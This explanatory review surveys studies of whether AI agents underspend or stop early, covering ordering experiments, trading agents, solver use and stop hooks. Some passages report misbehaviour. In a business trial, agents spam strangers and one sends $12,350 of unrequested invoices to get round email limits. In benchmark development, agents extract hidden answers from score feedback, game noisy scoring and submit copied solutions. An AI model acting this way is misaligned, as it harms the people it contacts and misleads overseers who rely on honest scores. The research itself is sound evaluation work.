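An agent that leaves money unspent or orders too little stock may be avoiding risk, or it may have arrived at the wrong amount for another reason. A single case of underspending can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing cases where the right amount differs can. A cautious buyer buys too little whether the right amount is large or small, while a buyer who pays too little attention to prices buys too little when it is large and too much when it is small.

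The newsvendor problem, a standard one in operations research, suits this test. A seller has to order stock before knowing how many customers will come, like a newspaper seller who buys the day's papers in the morning and can't return the leftovers.

### The best order

Suppose a shop buys an item for 3 francs and sells it for 12. Unsold items are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. If the shop orders one item too few, it misses 9 francs of profit, which is the shortage cost. If it orders one too many, it loses the 3 francs it paid, which is the leftover cost.

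Let F be the chance that the next item stays unsold. Ordering that item changes the average profit by

9 × (1 − F) − 3 × F.

The item is worth ordering as long as this is positive, which means as long as F is below 9/12, or 0.75. In general, the shop should keep adding items until the chance of having enough stock reaches

shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + leftover cost).

Three quarters of the possible demand levels are 225 or lower, so the best order is 225. If the item costs 9 francs instead of 3, the two costs swap, the ratio falls to 0.25, and the best order is 75.

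| Order | Average profit if an item costs 3 | Average profit if an item costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 564 | 114 |
| 150 | 903 | 3 |
| 225 | 1,017 | −333 |

Ordering 150, which is about the average demand, gives up 11% of the achievable profit when the item is cheap and 97% when it is expensive, even though it looks like a safe compromise. At the higher cost, any order above 151 loses money on average.

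A shop that dislikes losses would order fewer than 225 cheap items and fewer than 75 expensive ones, because it can lose money only on unsold stock. A shop that strongly wants to avoid running out would order more than the best amount at both costs. A shop that is only trying to guess demand would order about 150 every time, because that guess is closest to actual demand on average.

### What models order

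Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave both versions of this problem to older models, with extended reasoning switched off. They simulated 40 buyers per model, and each buyer placed 15 orders at each cost. They asked the models for the highest profit and did not tell them to imitate people. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave the same problem to three models, also for 15 rounds at a time, and told them the demand and profit after each round.

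The table combines the two studies. The last row comes from the experiment with human buyers, published in 2000, that both teams copied.

| Buyer | Average order when 225 is best | Average order when 75 is best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 184 | 171 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 175 | 150 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 164 | 150 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 150 | 146 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | 158 |
| GPT-3.5 | 147 | 144 |
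| GPT-4o mini | 117 | 110 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

(GPT-4 was in both studies. The table gives the result from Zhang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues got 182 and 175.)

The change in cost should move the order by 150 items. People moved their orders by 43, more than any of the models did. Qwen 2.5 72B moved its order by 26, and no other model moved its order by more than 14. Llama 8B even ordered more when the item was expensive.

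Simple caution can't produce this pattern. It would push orders below 75 when the item is expensive, and every model ordered at least 110.

Some models order too much or too little overall. The best orders for cheap and expensive items average 150, while GPT-4o mini's orders average 114 and GPT-4's average 178. Ordering more helps when items are cheap but hurts when they are expensive, and ordering less does the reverse. Always ordering GPT-4's average of 184 cheap items would earn within 4% of the best profit, but always ordering its average of 171 expensive items would lose almost 70 francs a round. GPT-4o mini's average orders would give up about a fifth of the achievable profit at either cost. It is the only model in the table that looks cautious, and it still ordered too many of the expensive items.

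In *AIM-Bench*, a set of inventory tests, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) measure the pull toward the middle with a single number, α. They assume that a buyer starts from the average demand, μ, and moves part of the way toward the best order, q*:

q = μ + (1 − α) × (q* − μ).

A buyer with α = 0 orders the best amount, and a buyer with α = 1 orders the average demand. In the shop described above, α = 0.7 would mean an order of about 173 cheap items. When the profit margin was high, GPT-4o had an α of 1 with one wording of the task and 0.925 with another. Qwen 2.5 72B had 0.70 and 0.74. DeepSeek-V3 reached 1.375, which means its order was even further from the best amount than average demand is. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no pull toward the average, so the habit isn't universal even among models of that generation.

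The two wordings provide another check on attitudes to risk. In one, the models had to maximize profit, and in the other they had to minimize the shortfall from what a buyer with perfect foresight would have earned. The best order is the same for both. People often avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses, but Zhao and colleagues found no such reversal in the models.

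### When the middle is the right answer

If the best order is the average demand, a pull toward the average can't cause an error, so ordering too little is better evidence of caution. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues meets this condition. An item costs $1 and sells for $2, so the shortage and leftover costs are equal, and daily demand is the sum of three dice. The best order is 10 or 11, in the middle of the range.

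The researchers described the payments in two ways. In the first version, the shop pays $1 for each item it orders and receives $2 for each sale. In the second, it receives $1 for each item it orders and pays back $2 for each item left over. The final profit is the same either way. GPT-4 ordered 11.4 items on average in the first version and 9.9 in the second, while Qwen 2.5 32B ordered 10.0 and 7.5. An order of 7 or 8 earns around $7 a day on average, compared with $8.08 for the best order, so Qwen's low orders in the second version lost roughly an eighth of the best average profit.

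This does look like caution, but it depends on the wording. The models ordered less when leftovers were presented as a bill than when they were presented as money already spent. The prompt also encouraged restraint, with an instruction to the model to try its best not to let its balance reach zero. Asking Llama 3.3 70B for an explanation first reduced the effect, as its orders rose from 9.2 to 10.0 in the pay-first version and from 7.9 to 9.5 in the pay-back version.

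The same researchers also had models sell goods at auction by setting a reserve price, the lowest price at which an item can sell. The most profitable reserve in this setup is 42, however many bidders there are. Six models set reserves averaging between 18 and 27. A low reserve is cautious because it makes a sale more likely. With a single bidder, the item sells about a quarter of the time at a reserve of 42 and earns 10.5 on average, compared with 37% of the time and 9.3 at a reserve of 25.

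However, the average bidder in this auction values the item at 25. A seller drawn toward the average would also set a reserve in the models' range, so the auction results could reflect either caution or the same pull toward the average that explains the newsvendor results.

### Cautious words and large orders

The models' explanations often sound cautious. Liu and colleagues found that "balance" was a dominant theme in the reasons models gave for their orders. The models wrote about avoiding excess stock when the item was cheap and about not missing sales when it was expensive. Each concern is the wrong one to emphasize at that cost, and each pushes the order toward the middle.

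In one round, after seeing high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 items when the best order was 75. It explained that it wanted to "balance profit maximization with inventory risk minimization". That explanation sounds prudent, but the order loses about 363 francs on average. In other rounds, a model calculated the best order correctly and then ordered a different amount, so a lack of mathematical knowledge doesn't explain all of the errors.

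Liu and colleagues also tried to remove risk from the problem by moving demand to between 901 and 1,200, so that every reasonable order makes a profit overall. The best orders became 1,125 and 975. GPT-4o ordered 1,126 and 976, GPT-4 ordered 1,112 and 980, and Llama 8B ordered about 1,000 both times. The researchers conclude from the remaining errors that risk aversion doesn't cause the models' bias.

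The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Its prompt also gave the formula for the best order, which the original prompt did not, so either change could explain why the two GPT models did so much better. Some risk also remained, since the shop still loses money on each unsold item. Percentage errors make Llama 8B look better than it was. Its order of cheap items was only 11% too low, but that is a shortfall of 123 items, compared with 77 in the original test.

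The newsvendor results are stronger evidence than this experiment that models are not simply too cautious, because the models ordered too much whenever the best order was low.

### Too much stock and too little

Most shops order repeatedly and can keep what they don't sell. *AIM-Bench* includes a task like this, in which demand and delivery times vary randomly. The shop pays to store stock and pays a penalty when it runs out.

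| Model | Average stock, in periods of demand | Share of periods out of stock | Average cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 25% | 332 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.1 | 29% | 542 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6.8 | 26% | 649 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 54% | 794 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 46% | 1,090 |

DeepSeek-V3 kept little stock and ran out more than half the time, which suggests it ordered too little. Qwen 2.5 72B kept almost three times as much stock as GPT-4.1 and ran out about as often. GPT-4o kept plenty of stock on average but still ran out in 46% of periods, so it seems to have ordered at the wrong times. The bias a study finds could therefore depend on which of these models it tests.

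Agents in longer supply chains tend to order too much rather than too little. Researchers often study such chains with the beer game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory pass orders up the chain and wait for deliveries. Human players tend to forget what they have already ordered and order again, which causes large swings in stock. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found the same mistake in language models, which gave too little weight to stock that was on its way. According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), Long and colleagues had to cap their agents' budgets, among other safeguards, to keep them from over-ordering in panic.

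### Newer models

The models in these ordering tests are old by the standards of late 2026, and results for newer ones don't show clearly whether they order too little or too much. *SabreAgent* (2026) includes scores for GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast on 1,320 inventory problems, but the scores don't distinguish between these two errors. When the models chose the orders themselves, they scored between 0.46 and 0.49. When they could revise a standard inventory formula's recommendation, Gemini's score rose from 0.49 to 0.54 and Grok's from 0.46 to 0.51, while GPT-5 Mini's stayed at 0.46.

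A strong model can also write an ordering rule instead of choosing every order by judgment. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a rule for a shop that loses any sale it can't fill immediately. The rule estimates how much usable stock the shop will have just before a new order arrives, which takes account of deliveries already on their way. It then orders

T − m − γ × s,

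where T is the target stock, m is the estimate, s is a measure of how uncertain the estimate is, and γ is an adjustable number. The rule also sets a maximum order and never orders less than zero.

Suppose the target is 100, the estimate is 60 and the uncertainty is 10. With γ = 0, the rule orders 40 items. With γ = −1 it orders 50 to guard against empty shelves, and with γ = 1 it orders 30 to guard against leftovers. Because γ makes the caution explicit, someone can compare it with the actual costs of running out and overstocking. If a model only writes that it is balancing the two risks, nobody can check how much weight it gave each.

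Better reasoning alone may not remove the pull toward the middle. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested four model families on 30 questions designed to reveal human biases. No family's reasoning model was less biased than a comparable model without reasoning. The models' answers mostly went against the usual human biases, except for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Average demand is an obvious anchor in an ordering problem, although this study didn't test ordering.

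### Half the money in cash

Trading agents keep a lot of their money in cash. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models trade in three replayed periods of the US stock market. Each agent started with $100,000 and made decisions after every fifth trading day. It could hold up to ten stocks from a list of 56 large companies, and its cash earned the interest rate on short-term government debt. The prompt didn't prescribe a trading style.

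| Period | Return of a fund tracking the S&P 500 | Agents' average share in stocks | Average returns of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, rising market | +12.1% | 57% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| 2022, falling market | −18.6% | 44% | −8.4% to +1.4% |
| 2020, crash and rebound | +17.2% | 49% | +0.9% to +25.4% |

(The returns are from runs that hid the companies' names and the dates.)

All six models earned less than the fund in the rising market and lost less in the falling one, mainly because they held less stock. The share of money in stocks ranged from 2% to 98% across individual runs, so the averages describe few runs well.

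The agents' caution also varied over time. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at its lowest point in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. An investor who always keeps half in cash misses some of the rebound but also avoids some of the crash. The agents entered the crash with most of their money in stocks and then missed much of the recovery.

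Several factors with little bearing on how much risk an investor should take also changed how much the agents invested. In 38 of 43 paired runs, Wang found that they held more of the market when they could see the companies' real names. Removing the news headlines raised GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks by 13.9 percentage points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 6.4.

### When is holding cash sensible?

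Whether holding cash leaves value unclaimed depends on what the investor wants. Suppose stocks gain 30% or lose 20% each year, with equal chances, and cash earns nothing. Stocks gain 5% a year on average, so an investor who wants the highest average wealth should put everything into them.

An investor who cares about long-run growth should not put everything in stocks that gain 30% in a good year and lose 20% in a bad one. One year of each turns $100 into $104, because 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. An investor who keeps a sixth of the money in cash, and restores that share each year, ends with $104.17. Keeping half in cash gives $103.50 and loses only 10% in a bad year, so someone who needs the money next year may reasonably prefer it.

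Wang's agents also had no evident skill at picking stocks that would have justified larger bets. Their trades did about as well as buying or selling a random stock from the same industry sector on the same day. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. With more money in stocks, the agents would have had more of the market's gains and losses, but nothing suggests they would have chosen better companies. Holding the cash in 2026 was a loss for an investor who wanted the market's full risk, but the right choice for one who wanted about half that risk.

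The agents readily changed how much they invested when the prompt told them to. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna a rule to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or unfavorable. The model's share in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points on average, and the largest drop in its portfolio's value shrank by 9.4 points. No rule in this test measurably improved its overall return or helped it pick better stocks. Rules to hold cash helped in the falling market of 2022 and hurt in the rebound of 2020.

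A rule to keep at least 30% in cash at all times lowered the share in stocks by 36.7 percentage points. Even if the agent had been fully invested before, it would then have had almost 37% in cash, so it kept more cash than the rule required.

Permission to take more risk had less effect. In another test, the prompt told three models that they could borrow to hold positions worth up to twice their own money, but none borrowed. This is one of the clearer signs of restraint in these studies, although borrowing would have given agents with no skill at picking stocks little more than a larger bet on the market.

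Other trading tests have found much bolder agents. In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) had models trade Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in early 2024. Under a rule that committed all the money to each trade, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o and Grok 4 gained about 30% on average, and their portfolios fell by up to about 12% from a peak. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model gained less than 4% and never fell by more than 2.5%. Grok 4 and GPT-4o mini became much more careful when they could commit only part of the money. Three stocks over one quarter are too small a sample to rank the models, but the results show that how bold a model appears depends strongly on the allocation rule.

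### Seven businesses and $300 each

Running a business requires an agent to find opportunities as well as decide how much to spend or stock. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes one company's small trial of this. Seven agents each received $300 in a bank account, a computer, an email address and a way to take payments. They had 72 hours and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now".

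None of the agents earned anything from a customer. The only income was $5 that one agent paid itself. The agents started with $2,100 in total and ended with $1,740.20, leaving 83% unspent. Almost all of them slept most of the time, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

The trial doesn't show that the unspent money could have earned anything, so that money may not be unclaimed value. The agents' advertising appeared 76 times, and their businesses attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers. If an agent's business idea is poor, not spending avoids a loss. The agents reduced computing costs by sleeping, but computation still cost Bottleneck Labs about $2,800, or $400 per agent, which is more than each agent had to invest.

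The unused hours are harder to defend, since the agents had been told to make as much money as they could and had found no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol set up a service for improving web pages and sent 20 messages offering it, but nobody replied. A human founder would usually then try to find out what was wrong with the offer.

Although the agents spent little, they were not careful in general. Together they sent 2,797 emails. Grok 4.5 collected addresses from a public thread for job seekers and repeatedly emailed them offers to rewrite their résumés. When Qwen 3.8 reached its email limits, it started sending invoices through a payment service, because the service would email them to the recipients. It sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. It had considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate sales method. Grok sent another $81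 of unrequested invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and canceled all the invoices.

We can't tell from this trial which model is the most cautious, because each model ran only once and two of the seven runs were cut short. But the trial does give a reason not to treat unspent money as a sign of safe behavior. Qwen spent almost nothing to send invoices that could have cost the recipients hundreds of dollars each, and a spending limit would not have prevented that.

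### Does training make models cautious?

Developers could be teaching models to hold back, either through written rules about money and side effects or by rewarding careful-sounding answers. The studies above can't confirm this, because they tested only finished models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models make human-like ordering decisions because developers train them on human instructions and preferences, but they didn't test any models without that training for comparison. Liu and colleagues blame the models' architecture instead, but the three models they compared also differ in many other ways.

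Measuring a model's attitude to risk is also difficult. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated risk aversion in four small models and found that they also favored options because of their position. A model that seems to prefer the safe option may therefore partly be choosing whichever option comes first. Step-by-step reasoning made this position bias much stronger in three of the models and reversed it in the fourth, and it had mixed effects on measured risk aversion.

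Caution varies between models from the same developer. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini ordered little stock at both costs, while GPT-4 ordered a lot. In the trading test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 took on 50% to 59% of the market's ups and downs, depending on the period, while the newer Haiku 5.5 took on 1% to 23%. Each percentage comes from a single run, and Anthropic may have changed its training between the two models, so the difference could be deliberate, a side effect or chance.

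Wang's cash rules show that a written instruction can reduce the amount an agent invests by at least a third of its money. A rule that a developer trains into a model could plausibly have a similar effect. To test this, researchers would need to train two copies of a model that differ only in that rule and give both the same budget. They should include tasks where the right amount to spend is low, because a model that spends less on everything would do better on those tasks and worse on the rest.

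## What makes models use more of what they are given?

A fix that recovers lost value gives some evidence about why the model lost it. If a solver repairs a bad packing, the model probably calculated or searched badly. If an agent improves its work after being told to carry on, it had stopped too soon. But a fix can also work around a weakness without showing what it was, so the most useful studies change one thing at a time.

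### A last check on the sack

The easiest fix is for the model or its harness to check the finished answer. It first adds the most valuable unpacked item that still fits, and repeats this until nothing more fits. It then tries exchanging each packed item for each unpacked one, and makes the exchange that gains the most.

The table applies this check to the four-item sack with a capacity of ten.

| First answer | Value | After additions | After the best single swap |
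|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 39 | 39 |
| B | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| B, D | 33 | 33 | 48 |
| A, D | 39 | 39 | 39 |

The additions catch every free improvement. The swap catches some rearrangement losses, such as the lazy bureaucrat's choice of B and D, where exchanging D for C gains 15 points. It misses the move from A and D to B and C, which changes two items at once. Taking the first swap that helps can also leave the packer stuck. Exchanging B for A in the choice of B and D raises the value to 39, but no single swap improves the resulting pair, A and D.

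Code can run this check almost instantly, even with dozens of items. But additions wouldn't improve GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on several of the *AlgoWorlds* problems where it lost a lot of value, because those answers were already complete. Single swaps might recover some of that loss, although they fail on the invented train route from earlier, where only changing both legs helps.

The check can also narrow down the cause. If it finds something that could still be added, the model overlooked an easy addition or added up the weights wrongly. If it finds nothing to add but a solver still does better, the model chose the wrong combination.

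### Handing the search to a solver

To use a solver, a model translates the problem into variables, an objective and constraints. For the sack, each letter is 1 if the item goes in and 0 if it stays out:

maximize 30a + 24b + 24c + 9d, subject to 6a + 5b + 5c + 3d ≤ 10.

The solver searches the combinations using branch and bound or a similar method, and returns B and C with a proof that no allowed combination has a value above 48. The model doesn't have to add up weights or decide when to stop searching.

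*OPT-Engine* (2026) compared writing solver code with reasoning entirely in text, using GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Text reasoning reached a performance limit as the problems grew, while solver code consistently did better. Smaller models often wrote code that failed to run, which limited their performance.

Results also depend on how much of the search the model writes itself. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models were most often correct when they described the problem in Python and passed it to OR-Tools, a library of solvers. When they wrote the whole program in plain Python, they were most likely to return a well-formed answer that the checker rejected. Asking them to add search shortcuts made some programs faster and others slower or less accurate. The risk of a worse program was greatest when a model replaced part of the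 solver's method with its own untested limits or fixed some choices in advance.

In the sack example, a model might fix a = 1 because A has the best value per unit of weight. The solver would then return A and D, worth 39, and report this as optimal. These results support the view that models lose value in the search, since giving the search to a solver helps, and letting the model do part of it can make the result worse.

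However, a solver can only solve the problem it receives. If the model copies the capacity as 9 instead of 10, the solver again returns A and D and again reports success. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) calls these silent formulation failures. Sending the solver's error messages back to the model addresses only the 21% to 31% of failures that are coding errors. On one set of 190 retail problems with many interacting constraints, the solver could solve 91.1% of the programs DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, but only 0.5% of the programs described the problem correctly. The figures for a Claude Opus model were 72.1% and 22.6%.

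One way to find a missing constraint is to change a limit in the problem and see whether the best value changes. This check raised the Opus model's share of correct programs to 31.1%. But the change has to be large enough. For example, raising the sack's capacity from 11 to 12 leaves the best value at 54 even when the program includes the weight limit.

*Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) found that models were right 93.9% of the time when a problem split into independent parts, but only 27.3% of the time on five tasks that called for adding variables during solving. Some correct programs were also very slow. For each model, the slowest tenth of the correct runs took 68% to 76% of the total solver time.

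Solvers therefore recover a lot of value when the problem is clearly stated. With messy business problems, translating the problem into a form the solver can use is harder than solving it, and a wrong translation can produce a poor answer that looks certified as optimal.

### Estimates from the model, division by an algorithm

A model can also hand over just the job of dividing a budget. In *ZEBRA*, a programming job goes through four phases, which are planning, breaking the task down, writing code and refining it. The model estimates how many tokens would bring each phase to about 50% and about 90% of its potential, and how much the phase can contribute at most. Software fits a curve to these estimates:

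gain = a × (1 − e^(−b × x)).

Here x is the money spent on the phase, a is the most the phase can contribute, and b determines how quickly the gains diminish. An algorithm then divides the money by water-filling, so that a little more money would add the same amount in every phase that receives funding.

Suppose there are two phases and ten cents to spend. Planning has a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and refining has a = 1 and b = 0.1. An equal split gives a total gain of 0.826. The best split gives planning 3.4 cents and refining 6.6, for a total gain of 0.855.

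The main test used 150 programming tasks, with a budget of half what the job cost without a limit. The better of *ZEBRA*'s two versions kept 94.4% of the quality achieved without a limit, compared with 88.1% when the model split the budget directly.

The researchers then gave the model its own fitted curves and asked it to split the budget. It scored more than four points lower than the algorithm did with the same curves. The model's estimates were useful, but it couldn't turn them into a good split. Asking it to reason step by step about the split didn't help. When it chose directly, it gave refining about half the budget whether the task was easy or hard. The algorithm gave refining 30% to 45% on easy tasks and 60% to 66% on the others.

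When the model split the budget directly, it also left 30.2% unspent, mostly in phases that couldn't use their share, compared with 20.1% for *ZEBRA*. The money went unspent because the model planned badly, not because it was reluctant to spend.

Estimating the curves costs about a third of the budget, on top of the job itself. When the estimates had to come out of the same budget, *ZEBRA* kept a small advantage at 80% of normal spending. On a set of question-answering jobs at 50%, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. A simpler rule, which divides money according to what each phase usually costs, also beat the model's direct split and came close to *ZEBRA*, but it requires records of earlier runs. Most of these tests used older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but *ZEBRA* also beat the direct split when DeepSeek V4 Pro made the estimates.

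### Rewarding better answers

Developers can also train a model to optimize without outside help. *NP-ENGINE* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) builds training material from ten kinds of hard problem, including knapsacks and delivery routes. For each kind, one program generates new problems of a chosen difficulty, another checks whether an answer obeys the rules, and a third uses a quick approximate method to find a good reference answer.

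During training, an answer that breaks a rule gets a reward of −1.5. The reward for a valid answer is its value divided by the reference value, or the reference value divided by the answer's value when lower is better. Correct formatting is rewarded separately. If the reference value for the sack is 48, the reward is 0.63 for A alone, 0.81 for A and D, and 1 for B and C.

A reward for validity alone would give all three packings the same score. It would even favor small packings, because they are less likely to exceed the limit. The graded reward gives the model a reason to look for something better, but it still discourages risk. Suppose the model has A and D and is considering a packing worth 48, but isn't sure of its weight. Trying it raises the expected reward only if the chance of breaking the limit is below 7.5%.

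Training Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, raised its share of valid answers from 29.6% to 93.1%. Average quality, with invalid answers counted as zero, rose from 14.6% of the reference to 46.6%. Dividing quality by the share of valid answers shows that the valid ones averaged roughly 49% of the reference before training and 50% after.

| Type of problem | Valid before | Valid after | Quality of valid answers before | Quality of valid answers after |
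|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph problems | 11.0% | 89.7% | 28% | 31% |
| Scheduling | 40.0% | 85.0% | 50% | 51% |
| Dividing a network | 67.0% | 99.0% | 51% | 54% |
| Selecting items | 26.7% | 93.7% | 57% | 84% |
| Route planning | 3.5% | 98.2% | 29% | 29% |
| All | 29.6% | 93.1% | 49% | 50% |

Only the selection problems, which include the knapsack, show a large improvement in the quality of valid answers. On the other problems, the model mostly learned to obey the rules. These figures may understate its progress, because many of the newly valid answers could be for harder problems. But OpenAI's o3 gave valid answers about as often as the trained model, and o3's average quality was 76.9%.

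A separate test on route planning suggests that grading against reference answers added little. Without the reference answers in the reward, training produced valid routes 90% of the time, with an average quality of 25.6%. With them, routes were valid 97% to 100% of the time and average quality was 26.9% to 29.0%, depending on the mix of easy and hard problems. The knapsack training by Astorga and colleagues, which scored each item choice, improved quality more. The two studies used different models and problems, but the contrast suggests that a small model learns more from feedback on each choice than from one score at the end.

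### Searching past the first answer

An agent researching a question often follows one line of search and stops at its first plausible answer. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) had a model build a tree of partial searches instead. The model proposes next steps and rates how much each completed step added. It rates progress rather than overall quality because models tend to overrate their own work.

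Software then chooses which branch to extend. A branch with rating V gets a weight of V^(1/r), where r is the share of the budget left. With two branches rated 0.8 and 0.4, the better one has a 67% chance of being next at the start, 80% with half the budget left, and 99.9% with a tenth left. The search begins broadly and narrows as the budget runs out. It normally continues after finding a valid answer until the budget is gone, then returns the answer with the highest rating.

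On four sets of questions, GPT-OSS-20B got 33.8% right using the tree with a limit of five tool calls. When it instead ran separate attempts and the most common answer was used, it got 19.4% right with five calls and 33.4% with twenty.

Exploring more was not enough by itself. With ten calls, separate attempts got 26.8% right, while a tree that picked its branches at random got 21.5%. Using the ratings to pick branches raised the tree's score to 30.9%, and also taking the remaining budget into account raised it to 38.8%. The model had been losing value by spending calls on poor lines of search. Just showing agents their remaining budget had a smaller effect in the search tests described earlier.

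The drawback is that the tree search keeps using its budget after it has found the right answer, so an easy question can use as much of it as a hard one.

### Refusing to let the agent stop

A harness can prompt an agent to keep working when it tries to finish early, instead of restarting it after it quits. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried this with six models in *Infrathon*, using a piece of code called a stop hook to send the prompt. They gave each model 25 tasks that involve improving the software used to train and run AI systems, with 12 or 24 hours for each task.

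The paper describes three runs in which the agent declared its work complete and then improved it. GLM 5.3 Flash raised its score by 24.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 14.0% and GPT-6 Astra by 7.3%. DeepSeek's gain came from loading data while training was already under way. The agents were able to do better and had stopped too soon.

The researchers selected those runs as examples, so they don't show what a typical agent would gain. Of all 150 runs, 135 improved during the second half of their time, but the median gain among runs that already had a positive score was only 3.05%. In 33 runs, the gain was over 10%. Some of these agents would have kept working anyway, and there were no runs without the hook for comparison. Still, a long stretch without progress was a poor reason to quit, since in 51 runs the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its budget without one.

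*EdgeBench* also uses a stop hook, and it restarts agents after crashes. GPT-5.5 typically quit *AutoLab* tasks after a fifth of the available time, but when it had to continue on *EdgeBench*, its average score rose from 36.8 after two hours to 48.4 after twelve. Claude Opus 4.8 improved by a similar amount, from 39.0 to 51.3. The two benchmarks use different tasks, but GPT-5.5 evidently quits early for some reason other than being unable to make further progress.

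Continuing the same run can also be better than starting again. On 17 *EdgeBench* tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 in one 12-hour run and 36.1 when the harness kept the best of six separate two-hour attempts. Hu and colleagues found that the benefit of a long run depends on the size of the job. With the same total computing time, the best of four short runs slightly outperformed one long run on small pieces of code, but reached only 77.3% of the long run's score on complete systems. Losing earlier work probably matters more on a large job.

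More elaborate ways to keep an agent working had mixed results. On 14 *EdgeBench* tasks, having the agent set a goal and keep it active until it had checked the result raised GPT-5.4's average from 26.1 to 31.8. GPT-5.5's average rose only from 42.6 to 43.1.

### Asking for evidence first

A stop hook treats finished and unfinished work alike. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tested a more selective rule that lets an agent finish only if it can support every part of its answer with evidence from the run.

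Suppose a user asks for total sales in three regions and the agent has looked up only two. To finish, the agent must submit a form that lists each required figure, the tool results behind it and the calculation that produced it. A program checks that the results exist, come from successful lookups and cover the right regions and dates, then repeats the calculation. Here it would find that one region is missing, reject the form with an explanation, and let the agent continue.

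When Liu started runs with the work incomplete, none of the 66 agents that had to provide evidence ended too early, compared with 40 of 66 under an existing control program with looser rules. But preventing an early ending did not usually lead to a finished answer. Liu also started 66 runs under each condition with all the evidence in place. Across both sets of runs, agents reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 runs under the evidence rule and 92 of 132 under the control program. Each run allowed only four decisions and three more tool calls, so some agents may have needed more time.

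The rule added an average of 0.9 turns, 4,653 tokens and a quarter of a cent to each run. It never delayed an agent that already had the evidence. Asking a model to review the whole record worked much worse. The reviewing model allowed 18 of the 66 premature endings and wrongly prompted the agent to continue in 21 of the 66 finished cases.

These were artificial tasks, and someone had to specify in advance what a complete answer needed. The rule also tests whether an answer is supported, not whether it is the best available. An agent that packed A and D could prove that they weigh nine and are worth 39. To catch the missing nine points, the harness would have to require stronger evidence, such as a solver's proof or an upper limit on the possible value.

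### Wasted effort and gamed scores

Extra time helps only if the agent can tell whether its changes work. In one *Infrathon* run, Qwen 3.8 Flash compared 20 versions of a program, but every test ran the same stored copy. Qwen found the problem, cleared the copy and had to repeat the comparison. GLM 5.3 Flash changed one function and then tested another with the same name.

Long runs with repeated scoring also give agents more chances to raise the score without doing the task. During the development of *EdgeBench*, one agent was supposed to predict the flow of a fluid around a cylinder. The scoring program reported the error for each case, and over more than 400 submissions the agent used those errors to work out the hidden answers. It then submitted a table of those answers and got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best submission that modeled the physics scored 0.165.

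Another agent was writing a program to play the game NetHack, whose levels vary at random. It recognized that more variation improved its chance of one very good result, so it removed a setting that had made the results repeatable. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484. Keeping the best result makes restarts safe when scores are reliable, but it rewards luck when they are noisy.

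These cases don't show that pressure to continue caused the cheating, because the researchers didn't compare them with shorter runs. They revised or dropped the affected tasks, limited submissions and hid more of the scoring details. Hu and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol review each submission before it was scored. It rejected one in which Claude Opus 5.5 had downloaded part of a human-made solution and submitted it as its own. It also rejected solutions by DeepSeek and Claude that passed the public tests but changed a calculation the task required. After these rejections, the agents corrected their work or went back to an earlier version.

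## Do models choose to settle for good enough?

If an agent improves its work when prompted to continue, it was able to do better, but it may not have decided that its earlier work was good enough. It may have believed it already had the best answer, or it may tend to stop once it has submitted something.

### Selling a house

The standard theory of settling comes from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists of the time usually assumed that people know all their options, can put a value on every outcome, and pick the best. Simon saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex. He proposed that they set a threshold, called the aspiration level, between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes, then examine options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one.

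Simon gives the example of a person selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable. Although $25,000 is better than $16,000, Simon argued that buyers may come one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next.

An aspiration level turns the search for an optimum into a search for a feasible answer. In the four-item sack, "worth at least 35" becomes a second constraint, alongside the weight limit. A and D, worth 39, meet both constraints, so the packer stops without checking whether B and C are worth more. This can save a lot of work. Simon tried it on two chess positions in which the next sixteen moves could be played in about 10²⁴ ways. Because he looked for a good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

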